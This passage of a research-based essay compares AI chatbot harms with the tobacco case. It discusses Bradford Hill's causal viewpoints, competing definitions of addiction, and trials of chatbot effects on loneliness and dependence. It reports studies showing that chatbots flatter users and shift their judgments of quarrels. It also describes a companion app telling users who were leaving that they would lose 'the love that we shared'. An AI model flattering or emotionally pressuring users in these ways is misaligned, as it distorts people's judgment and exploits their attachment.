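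Common harms can't produce risk ratios as high as those for lung cancer. If 20 per cent of non-users are lonely, users can be at most five times as likely to be lonely, because at that rate every user would be lonely. Lung cancer was so rare among non-smokers that the risk for smokers could be ten times as high. Researchers who study loneliness or low mood will therefore need randomised trials much more than Doll and Hill did.

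But a small ratio doesn't show that a product is safe. Hill noted that smokers died of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate of non-smokers. He thought there was good evidence that smoking was a cause of these deaths too, but admitted that it was much easier to imagine diet or lack of exercise producing a difference of that size.

### Bradford Hill's viewpoints

In his 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal.

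| Viewpoint | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? |
| Consistency | Do different researchers, using different methods, find the same thing? |
| Specificity | Is the association limited to particular people and diseases? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the disease? |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? |
| Plausibility | Does current biology offer a mechanism? |
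| Coherence | Does a causal explanation fit what we know about the disease? |
| Experiment | Does the disease become rarer when people remove the suspected cause? |
| Analogy | Has something similar already proved harmful? |

The evidence on smoking was strong on most of these. As evidence of consistency, Hill cited 29 case-control and 7 cohort studies. He did not intend the nine as a checklist, and he said that none of them could settle the question and none was required. For example, he thought it unreasonable to demand plausibility, because biologists might not have discovered the mechanism yet.

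Hill discusses analogy last, in two sentences. He says that judging by analogy is fair "in some circumstances", citing thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it, and rubella, an infection that can also harm the fetus. Knowing their effects, he writes, we would surely accept "slighter but similar evidence" about another drug or another viral disease in pregnancy.

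By "slighter," Hill means that the earlier disaster lowers the amount of evidence we need. Before thalidomide, a doctor who saw a handful of deformed babies whose mothers had taken the same pill might have put it down to chance. After thalidomide, the same cases would be alarming, because everyone knew that a medicine could do this. But Hill still requires "similar" evidence about the new drug, and doesn't say that we should condemn it just because thalidomide was harmful.

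Hill's word "similar" limits the kind of evidence, and his examples limit the kind of product. He reasons from one drug in pregnancy to another, and from one virus in pregnancy to another. The epidemiologist Mervyn Susser took him to mean that once one member of a class has proved harmful, we can ask for less evidence about other members. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* reports both this reading and a sharp reply from Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland, who objected that imaginative scientists "can find analogies everywhere". They thought that an analogy at best suggests more detailed hypotheses.

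The objection is a good one against loose comparisons, but Susser's reading largely holds if the members of the class share whatever caused the harm, a condition much like Bartha's tests. Hill's remark therefore applies much more easily from one AI product to another than from cigarettes to chatbots. If good trials showed that one companion app made teenagers more isolated, we could reasonably accept weaker evidence about a second app that worked the same way.

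Hill also thought that how much evidence we need depends on what we plan to do. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on "relatively slight" evidence, because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. He wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes that they enjoyed. The low harm of a mistaken restriction is a separate reason for acting early, and it doesn't depend on a comparison with thalidomide. Someone who wants quick restrictions on an AI product should therefore say whether their reason is that the tobacco analogy is evidence of harm, or that the restriction would do little harm if the product turned out to be safe.

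### The delay came after the evidence

| Year | Evidence or official action |
|---|---|
| 1939 | A German study finds 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer, and 14 among 86 healthy men |
| 1950 | Five case-control studies link smoking to lung cancer |
| 1956 | The British doctors study shows death rates rising with the amount smoked |
| 1957 | An American study group and Britain's Medical Research Council both conclude that smoking causes lung cancer |
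| 1959 | Cornfield and colleagues answer Fisher, and the US Public Health Service calls smoking the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer |
| 1962 | The Royal College of Physicians in London reports on smoking |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General's committee publishes its report |
| 1966 | The first health warnings appear on American cigarette packets |
| 1971 | The United States bans cigarette advertising on television and radio |

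By the mid-1950s there was strong evidence that smoking caused disease. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, wrote that there was "no doubt whatsoever" that the indications of danger were very strong, and that every attempt to clear smoking had failed. In 1957 the American study group set up by four major health organisations said that the evidence was "beyond reasonable doubt". Warnings first appeared on American cigarette packets nine years later, and the lung cancer death rate among American men kept rising until about 1990.

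Doctors were responsible for part of the delay. Most of them smoked, and Thun describes the medical profession as being as unreceptive as the public. The method was also so unfamiliar that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over one of the 1950 papers until Wynder and Graham submitted a larger study with similar results. The tobacco companies did much to prolong the doubt. Cornfield and his colleagues remarked in 1959 that people would generally have accepted the same findings as beyond dispute if they had concerned a new product without a large industry behind it.

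The most harmful delay in acting on cigarettes came after researchers had found a tenfold risk in several large studies. That delay is a good reason to act promptly on strong evidence, but it is much less useful for deciding what to do with weak evidence. This limits the argument, which people sometimes make, that governments should not wait for proof about chatbots as they did about cigarettes. A government that had acted on the German study of 1939 would have saved many lives, but we remember that study because it turned out to be right. To know whether acting on such early signs is generally wise, we would also need to count the ones that came to nothing.

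### Which year is it for AI products?

People who compare AI products with tobacco often ask whether we are at the equivalent of 1950, when major studies linked smoking to lung cancer, or 1964, when the US Surgeon General's report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. They are assuming that AI products will also prove harmful. If a product is harmless, there will be no equivalent of the 1950 findings, however long we wait.

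Even for tobacco, the evidence became strong at different times for different harms. The case on lung cancer was strong by 1956, but the Surgeon General's 1964 report still described tobacco use as habituating, and the office did not conclude that cigarettes were addicting until 1988 (Surgeon General, 1989). A single date for "the evidence on AI" would also be misleading, since it would cover dependence, delusion, self-harm and loss of skill.

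The long latency between exposure and lung cancer makes dating harder still. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *retour sur le lien entre tabac et cancer du poumon* describes a fourfold rise in deaths about twenty years after a similar rise in cigarette consumption. In the first two decades of the twentieth century, before most of that damage had appeared, lung cancer killed about 1 British man in 100,000 each year. At that rate, a researcher who followed 10,000 men for five years would have expected about half a death. He would have found no evidence of harm and might have wrongly concluded that cigarettes were safe.

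ChatGPT is four years old. If it causes a harm that takes twenty years to appear, good studies today could find nothing, just as a study of cigarettes would have found nothing in 1910. Loss of skill might be such a harm, if it builds up over a school career. But the same studies would also find nothing if the product were harmless, so the possibility of a delay can explain missing evidence but is not evidence of harm. A twenty-year study would also be of limited use, because companies replace their models so often that the results would describe products that were no longer available.

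Latency matters much less for harms said to appear quickly. The Amsterdam consultant whose delusions followed his use of ChatGPT fell ill within months. If AI products often did this to people, researchers could compare users with similar non-users now instead of waiting until the 2040s. A tenfold difference ought to show up in large enough studies. The decades that lung cancer took to develop therefore can't explain a lack of evidence for harms that are said to occur within months.

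## Whether AI products are addictive in the way drugs are

Dependence is a harm that can appear quickly, since some people become dependent on a drug within a year of first using it. Researchers have already found many heavy chatbot users, and some who call themselves addicted. Whether these people have anything like a drug addiction depends on the definition of addiction.

### Addiction, dependence and habit

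*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) adopts a definition of addiction by the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman. A person is addicted to a behaviour that brings pleasure or relief if they repeatedly fail to control it and continue despite significant negative consequences. By this standard, heavy use alone is not addiction. For example, someone who talks to a companion app for three hours every evening and suffers no harm from it is not addicted.

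*Tolerance* means needing more of something to get the same effect. *Withdrawal* means the unpleasant symptoms a person has after stopping. Heavy drinkers who stop may shake or have seizures, while the withdrawal psychologists describe in gamblers and gamers is mostly emotional.

*Dependence* is a more ambiguous word. Pharmacologists use it for the body's adaptation to a drug, and a patient who takes morphine for pain can become dependent in this way without being addicted. Psychiatrists have also used it for a wider disorder that includes failed attempts to stop. In everyday English, it can simply mean relying on something, as people depend on their glasses. In a survey report, "dependence on ChatGPT" could mean any of these.

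A *habit* is something a person does with little thought in response to a familiar cue, such as opening an app when they sit down on a train. A habit can be strong and frequent without involving craving or causing harm.

Psychiatrists rely on two manuals, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) explains that the current editions of both recognise gambling disorder. Gaming disorder is a diagnosis in ICD-11, but DSM-5-TR lists it only as a condition for further study. Neither manual includes chatbot addiction.

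The DSM and ICD-11 define problem gaming differently. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine DSM criteria, which include preoccupation, tolerance, withdrawal, loss of control and deceiving others about the time spent. A gamer must meet five of them within a year to be diagnosed. ICD-11 requires impaired control, a growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences, but it does not require tolerance or withdrawal.

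The American Psychiatric Association moved gambling into its chapter on addictions in 2013, citing evidence that gambling activates the brain's reward system much as drugs do and produces similar symptoms. Eken and colleagues describe a fall among long-term drug users in D2 dopamine receptors, which help restrain behaviour, and report similar findings in behavioural addictions. The World Health Organization based its decision to recognise gaming disorder on reviews of the evidence, expert consensus, and the fact that clinics in many countries were already treating people for it.

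A brain scan showing that chatbots activate the reward system would not be enough to put them in the same category as drugs, because dopamine signals any outcome that is better than expected, including a good meal. Research on gambling also documented patients whose gambling had severely damaged their lives, which is the scarcest kind of evidence for chatbots.

### How many drug users become dependent

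The standard benchmark comes from *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994). Between 1990 and 1992, interviewers asked a nationally representative sample of 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54 about nine signs of dependence, such as withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down. The researchers counted people as dependent if they had ever had at least three of the signs and the trouble had lasted a month or kept coming back.

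*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero et al., 2011) used a later survey to estimate the chance that a user would ever become dependent. Drug Policy Facts quotes the paper's estimates for the first ten years of use.

| Substance | Users who had become dependent (1994 study) | Within ten years of first use (2011 study) | Over a lifetime (2011 study) |
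|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23.1% | – | – |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

Most people who try heroin do not become dependent on it. The share who do could easily be anywhere from 12 to 34 per cent, since the estimate comes from a sample in which only about 120 people had used the drug. The fact that most people use ChatGPT without trouble therefore doesn't show that it isn't addictive.

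The figures also depend heavily on how long after first use researchers measure dependence. Among people who became dependent on nicotine, it took about 27 years from first use for half of them to do so. Chatbots are too new for a lifetime figure, so the fairest comparison is with the early years of drug use. *Initial Drug Sensitivity and Vulnerability to Substance Use Disorders* (Smith and Grisel, 2026) reports that 5.3 per cent of drinkers and 13 per cent of opioid users develop a disorder within the first year. The paper counts any substance use disorder, which is a broader category than dependence and gives higher figures. Over time, 34.1 per cent of cannabis users develop a disorder, nearly four times the share in the 1994 study.

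Addiction rates also depend on whom researchers count as a user. Anthony and colleagues included everyone who had tried a drug even once. Dawson, Stjepanovic and colleagues (2024), in *The prevalence of cannabis use disorders in people who use medicinal cannabis*, estimated that 25 per cent of people who take cannabis as medicine have a cannabis use disorder. Medicinal users mostly take the drug regularly, so we would expect a larger share of them to have problems than of people who tried it once. For the same reason, results from a survey of weekly chatbot users are not comparable with the 9.1 per cent in the table.

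No one has produced an equivalent figure for chatbots. Chalkidis and Søgaard, who want developers to treat addiction as a serious risk, acknowledge that epidemiological data on its extent are still lacking. Even a low rate would matter, because 1 per cent of a billion users is ten million people.

### The argument that chatbots are addictive

Put step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. Some people use chatbots compulsively, for longer than they intend.
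2. They try to cut down and fail.
3. They feel distress when they stop.
4. They carry on even though it damages their work, sleep or relationships.
5. Features of the products help to cause this behaviour.
6. So the products are addictive in the way drugs are.

Premise 5 is needed because some people would get into trouble with almost any absorbing activity. If chatbots merely attract such people, they are no more addictive than whatever those people would have done instead.

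Shen and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence for the first four premises. They searched Reddit for posts containing words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 forums. Users said that their chatbot use conflicted with the rest of their lives and that they had relapsed after trying to quit. Some were absorbed in role-play with invented characters, some in a relationship with a simulated friend or partner, and some in endless questions and answers. Sexual content came up in several cases. Replacing the chatbot with another activity seemed to help the role-players more than the others.

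These accounts are good evidence that some people have such problems. They can't show how common the problems are, because the researchers looked specifically for people who talked about addiction. No clinician examined the writers, so we also don't know how many would have met the criteria for a disorder.

Shen and colleagues trace the appeal to what they call the "AI Genie", a user's ability to get exactly what he wants with hardly any effort. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the University of British Columbia's announcement of the study, suggests that design could be partly to blame. Researchers have proposed several features that might contribute:

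- **Unpredictable rewards.** Slot machines keep people playing by paying out at irregular intervals. A chatbot can answer the same request differently each time, so a disappointed user may try again for something better.
- **Agreement and warmth.** Chatbots tend to side with the user, which makes them easier company than most people.
- **No natural end.** A human friend eventually has to go to bed, but a companion app is always available.
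- **Prompts to return or stay.** Apps send notifications, and a message that Character.AI showed to users deleting their accounts warned that they would lose "the love that we shared".

The business model gives companies a reason to keep such features. Psychiatric Times (2025) compares free chatbots to the samples a drug pusher hands out at a schoolyard, with the profit coming later from advertising and data. But supermarkets also give away free samples of ordinary food. A company's motive to increase use doesn't show that its design succeeds in doing so, or that it succeeds by weakening people's control.

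Surveys link some of the features to addiction scores. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey of 529 members of Chinese online knowledge communities, in which emotional attachment to the AI predicted addiction better than absorption in using it did. In another survey, of almost 600 American users of AI friendship apps, people scored higher on addiction if they were lonely or saw the app as always available and agreeable. These surveys can't establish which came first, because a person who already uses an app compulsively may come to see it as a warm and reliable friend. To test premise 5, researchers would need to change a feature for some users and not for others.

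One line of research borrows a method from studies of drugs, in which people choose between a dose and a sum of money. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* (2026) cites a study in Bogotá in which young adults, under certain conditions, found AI tools more rewarding than money. This shows that they valued the tools but doesn't show that they were addicted, since a student with an essay due the next day might also pay a lot for a library book.

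*Brainrot* is mainly about how little attention AI developers and researchers pay to addiction and deskilling, the loss of skills through lack of practice. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documents that seven leading developers published about their models between 2022 and 2025, and found that both risks received much less attention than hate speech or cyberattacks. In about 18,000 papers from the main AI conferences of 2025, they found 10 on cognitive and mental health risks, of which two concerned addiction and none deskilling. They blame this partly on company incentives, since a firm has little commercial reason to encourage people to use its product less. The search does show that the field has neglected these risks, but they could still turn out to be small.

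### What the questionnaires measure

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, make the main case against calling heavy chatbot use an addiction. They say the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (being unable to cope with work or daily life), and that existing research doesn't provide it. They found at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warn that these could lead to ordinary behaviour being labelled an illness and treated needlessly. People made similar claims about earlier technologies, including radio in 1941.

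A questionnaire about drug addiction can mislead when the drug's name is replaced with that of a useful tool. Thinking about heroin all day and feeling uneasy without it suggest addiction. But a programmer who uses a chatbot for work also thinks about it for much of the day, and feels uneasy when it stops working an hour before a deadline. He might score high on both questions without having lost control of his chatbot use.

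Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found this sort of problem throughout. Nearly all the studies were surveys, and most were of students. Several had adapted scales for smartphones or social media, and one had taken seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Another study's scale combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information". The first statement suggests a loss of control, while the second might only mean that ChatGPT is good at finding information. Dagnino and colleagues conclude that most of the scales assume problematic AI use resembles gambling or gaming, and that researchers should test this assumption instead.

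The reviewed studies consistently found more depression among people with higher scores for compulsive use. This is a reason for concern, but the explanation may be that depressed people turn to chatbots for comfort.

The number of scales has kept growing, and *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a 2026 review, counts at least seven. One is the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which researchers developed with 1,040 Taiwanese adults and which covers preoccupation, loss of control and impairment. Higher scores indicate more severe problems but do not amount to a diagnosis. According to *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* defines "high" as the top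 quarter of scores, so a quarter of the original sample had to score "high", regardless of their health. A news report that a quarter of researchers were at high risk of AI addiction would only restate that definition. The scale's developers say that it should not be used for diagnosis.

Social media researchers have already run into this problem. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions the use of total scores on questions based on drug criteria to separate healthy users from ill ones. People's own judgments can be unreliable too. To Vima describes an experiment with 824 adults who used Instagram. When the researchers encouraged them to see frequent use as possibly addictive, most readily did so, and many accepted the label without having any symptoms. An Instagram user may have only a strong habit and may come to call it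 an addiction because other people do.

Conversely, people who consider themselves dependent can get low scores. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots did not, as a group, score as dependent on the existing scales. They used chatbots more often than the other participants and were more likely to say that chatbots made life easier, but they mostly denied using them to manage their feelings. When participants described dependence in their own words, they wrote about constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and about losing abilities and confidence as a result.

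The share of young adults who agreed with the statement (74 of 290, or 26 per cent) is not comparable with the share of heroin users who became dependent in the 1994 study, although it is higher. The young adults were all weekly users and had only agreed with a statement, while the heroin users had reported at least three signs of a disorder. Many of the 74 seem to have meant something closer to deskilling than to addiction. Half of the study's researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, but the finding is a problem for both critics and companies, because scales built on drug addiction may overstate how many users are ill and also miss the harm that users themselves complain about.

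### Harm without a diagnosis

Shen and colleagues accept that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as a disease, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. A product can do harm without addicting anyone. A teenager who sleeps five hours a night because of a companion app is worse off even if he meets only two of the criteria for a disorder. *Brainrot* cites a study of doctors who performed colonoscopies less well after getting used to AI assistance. The AI was not a chatbot, and nobody suggests that the doctors craved it, but their worse performance could harm patients.

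Critics of the addiction label should accept that AI products can do harm without being addictive. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues show that the evidence doesn't justify a diagnosis, but this doesn't mean that chatbots are harmless. A campaigner who says it doesn't matter whether lost sleep counts as addiction, though, can no longer use what we know about nicotine to support her claim. She needs evidence that the app makes people lose sleep. The comparison with drugs also implies that users can't simply stop, which is often the reason given for restricting a product that adults say they enjoy. If they can stop when they want to, that reason fails, although others may remain.

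### A study that could decide it

The most direct test would be to take chatbots away from people at random. Researchers could recruit 1,000 daily users, some who mainly use a companion app and some who mainly use an assistant for work. They would pay a random half to stay off chatbots for four weeks while the rest carried on as usual. Everyone would report their mood, sleep and cravings several times a day, and software would record any lapses. Another group could give up online maps or search engines, to show how much of any irritation comes simply from losing a useful tool.

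The results should differ according to what the users have:

| | Feelings after stopping | Lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Craving and low mood, even with nothing to do | Frequent, despite payment and a wish to stop |
| Habit | Little distress | At the usual times and places, fading as the cues change |
| Reliance on a tool | Annoyance when there is work to do | Mostly before deadlines |

The researchers would have to avoid the word "addiction" when recruiting, since participants who expected withdrawal might report it. They would also have to count dropouts, because the most dependent users would be the most likely to leave. If people who use AI companions showed signs of addiction but people who write reports with ChatGPT did not, a single verdict on "AI" would be wrong.

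Withdrawal symptoms alone would not show that AI products are addictive. Coffee drinkers get headaches when they stop, yet DSM-5-TR lists caffeine use disorder only as a condition for further study. It would be more informative to know whether people who wanted to stay off the products managed to, and whether those who kept relapsing were suffering real harm. A lack of withdrawal symptoms wouldn't rule out addiction either, because ICD-11 doesn't require them for a diagnosis of gaming disorder.

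A comparison with tobacco would also need a survey like the 1990–92 one, with diagnostic interviews of a representative sample of people who had ever tried a chatbot. Testing premise 5 would require a separate experiment, in which some users got a less agreeable version of an app, or one that ended conversations after an hour. If fewer of them lost control of their use than users of the standard version, the design would be partly responsible. Companies can best run this experiment because they can change their software for some users and already have records of what people do next.

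## What studies of chatbot users have found

Between May and July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran a shorter version of the experiment just described, paying ChatGPT users to go without AI (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day, using a browser extension to block more than thirty services. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, not for company.

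Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move someone in the middle of a hundred people ranked by loneliness down about four places. The two-week group also reported seeing more people in person and feeling better supported, and their working hours did not change significantly. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

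The true effect could plausibly be close to zero or nearly twice as large as the estimate. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, against 14 per cent of the two-week group, perhaps because the researchers paid them $5.71 for abstaining and paid the two-week group $80. Uneven dropout can bias a comparison, though the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for it. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those giving up AI for two weeks may have made a special effort to see their friends.

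The experiment also gives some evidence about addiction. If withdrawal were common among ordinary users, giving up AI should have lowered their mood, but Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished, 49 broke the ban at least once, but they could have done so because of a craving or because they had a deadline to meet. People who would not give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, so the most dependent users were probably missing.

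### Friendlier and more flattering chatbots

Other researchers have varied how a chatbot behaves, which begins to test whether its design causes dependence. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter their users. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship.

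Users of the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, although they spent about as much time with other people. They scored 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this made those people seem less satisfying. This is evidence that flattery makes a chatbot worse for its users, but it doesn't show whether they would have been better off with no chatbot, because the neutral one might have done its users some good.

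The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked on two larger trials. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On scales from 0 to 100, users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and about 6 points more interest in having an AI companion in future. Users found the warm versions more engaging at first, but most of that advantage had gone by the end of the month.

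Some psychologists associate addiction with wanting something more while liking it less, and Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23 per cent of participants. That figure alone is weak evidence of addiction, because wanting and liking can each rise or fall, and random drift could put about a quarter of people in each of the four combinations. The comparison between chatbot versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Showing the pattern still isn't a diagnosis, since it is based on ratings of sadness and enjoyment, not on failed attempts to stop.

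The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, and the trial was large enough to make an average difference of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. A warm chatbot can apparently increase attachment within a month without making the average user more depressed than a cold one would. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off.

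The other trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), had 2,302 participants. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later said that they had followed its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice brought no significant long-term gain in well-being compared with a casual conversation. Because people readily follow the advice, bad advice could do real damage, even though the average effect on well-being in this trial was negligible.

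### Compared with what?

A single conversation had much larger effects in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which *Science* published in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a critical one. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering chatbot judged themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

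In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person in a quarrel whom Reddit users had agreed was in the wrong, so flattering them was misplaced, at least by Reddit's standards. In the live chats, nobody could tell who had been right, so some participants may have stopped apologising for something that was never their fault, which would leave them no worse off.

Ben Tappin, who studies political persuasion, objects more generally in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the user would have done otherwise. In one of the *Science* experiments, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people have an adviser like that. Without a chatbot, they would probably brood on the quarrel alone or talk to a spouse or friend, who might well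 take their side too. The 49 per cent figure has the same weakness, because it compares chatbots with advice columnists and strangers online.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues included one in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did, and considered that person's perspective just as much. The two studies measured slightly different things, but this result suggests that part of the effect in the *Science* study may come from the critical chatbot's disapproval.

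The *Science* study is still useful to a company deciding how its chatbot should respond, because the company has to choose between versions. It is much less useful for deciding whether society would be better off without chatbots. The choice of comparison hardly matters for cigarettes, since almost anything a smoker might do instead is healthier, but it can determine whether a chatbot looks good or bad, as studies of loneliness illustrate.

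Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues ran some of the experiments in which chatbots did best. Tappin describes one in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers also found that an AI companion eased loneliness more than video games or social media did. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a longer trial with 296 new university students, who each day either texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal.

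*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games. The study with the longest follow-up was reported in PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, and its comparison group had access to counselling and mental health events.

| Chatbot use compared with | People and length | Loneliness among chatbot users |
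|---|---|---|
| YouTube, or sitting alone (De Freitas) | One session of 15 minutes | Lower |
| A stranger online (De Freitas) | One session of 15 minutes | About the same |
| A daily journal entry (UBC Psychology) | Students, two weeks | About the same |
| Texting another student (UBC Psychology) | Students, two weeks | Higher |
| Word games (Guingrich and Graziano) | 183 people, three weeks | No significant effect on social health |
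| Counselling and health education (PsyPost) | Follow-ups at one, three and five months | Lower |
| Going without AI (Zhao and colleagues) | 625 ChatGPT users, two weeks | Slightly higher |

The stranger did no better than the chatbot over 15 minutes, but a fellow student did better over two weeks. This may be because another student can become an acquaintance, while the comfort of a chatbot wears off. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that their warm versions lifted people's mood after a conversation, but less so as the weeks went by.

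Some of the most favourable results come from chatbots in programmes designed to improve mental health. The participants who used Replika followed a plan that included psychological assessments, so the chatbot may not have caused all of their improvement. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a well-being app. Students' loneliness fell in both groups but faster among those with the app, which also improved their positive feelings. Two of the paper's authors work for the app's maker and a third holds shares in it. The analysis was strict, though, because it counted everyone offered the app, including those who barely used it.

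Tappin also discusses a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had adapted for therapy. Symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list. However, waiting for treatment can be stressful and may have worsened the comparison group's symptoms. Trials like these are good evidence that developers can build a chatbot that helps people, but much weaker evidence about general-purpose chatbots, much as we learn little about cigarettes from a trial of nicotine patches.

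Zhao and colleagues come closest to the comparison Tappin wants, because their participants replaced AI with whatever they would naturally do without it. Tappin recommends abstinence experiments for this purpose, but nobody has yet run one as large as Zhao's with people who mainly use companion apps.

### Heavy users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and saw less of other people. This doesn't prove that heavy use makes people lonely, because participants chose how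 much time to spend beyond the five-minute minimum.

However, the researchers did not assign how much each person used the chatbot. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose month was going badly might have both talked to the chatbot more and become lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused the fall.

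The conditions the researchers assigned seem to have made little difference. The March 2025 version of the paper reports small advantages for voice over text, but the abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. Because the versions differ, the voice finding is too fragile to support a claim about chatbots in general. The average participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, far less than people who describe themselves as addicted.

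In a cohort study, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 people over twelve months, according to 404 Media. PsyPost reported in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that people who felt isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used them more tended to feel more isolated afterward. The two seem to reinforce each other. The researchers accounted for breakups and house moves, but they couldn't measure every reason a person might gradually lose touch with others.

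*Living with AI Companions* (2026) similarly argues that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being because people have less contact with each other, but the direct link it found was negligible. After adjusting for earlier well-being, three measures of intensity and companionship had associations of −0.05 to −0.01 with later well-being among people who kept using the chatbots, and none was statistically significant. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports that a Stanford study of Character.AI users found the most cause for concern among people with few social ties. An average close to zero could therefore hide harm to isolated users and benefit to others.

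In Zhao and colleagues' study, people became less lonely after giving up AI, but the size of the drop was unrelated to how long they had been using it each day. It was larger among those who had held their accounts for longer. If time spent with AI were making people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping, so the result is some reason to suspect that heavy users are lonelier mainly because of their circumstances. The participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, though, and heavy use of a companion app could be different.

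### Learning and skill

There are many studies of AI and learning, but most cannot separate cause from effect. Education Week reported in November 2026 that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers had found only 52 that could. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The other papers offer schools little evidence for either banning chatbots or buying them.

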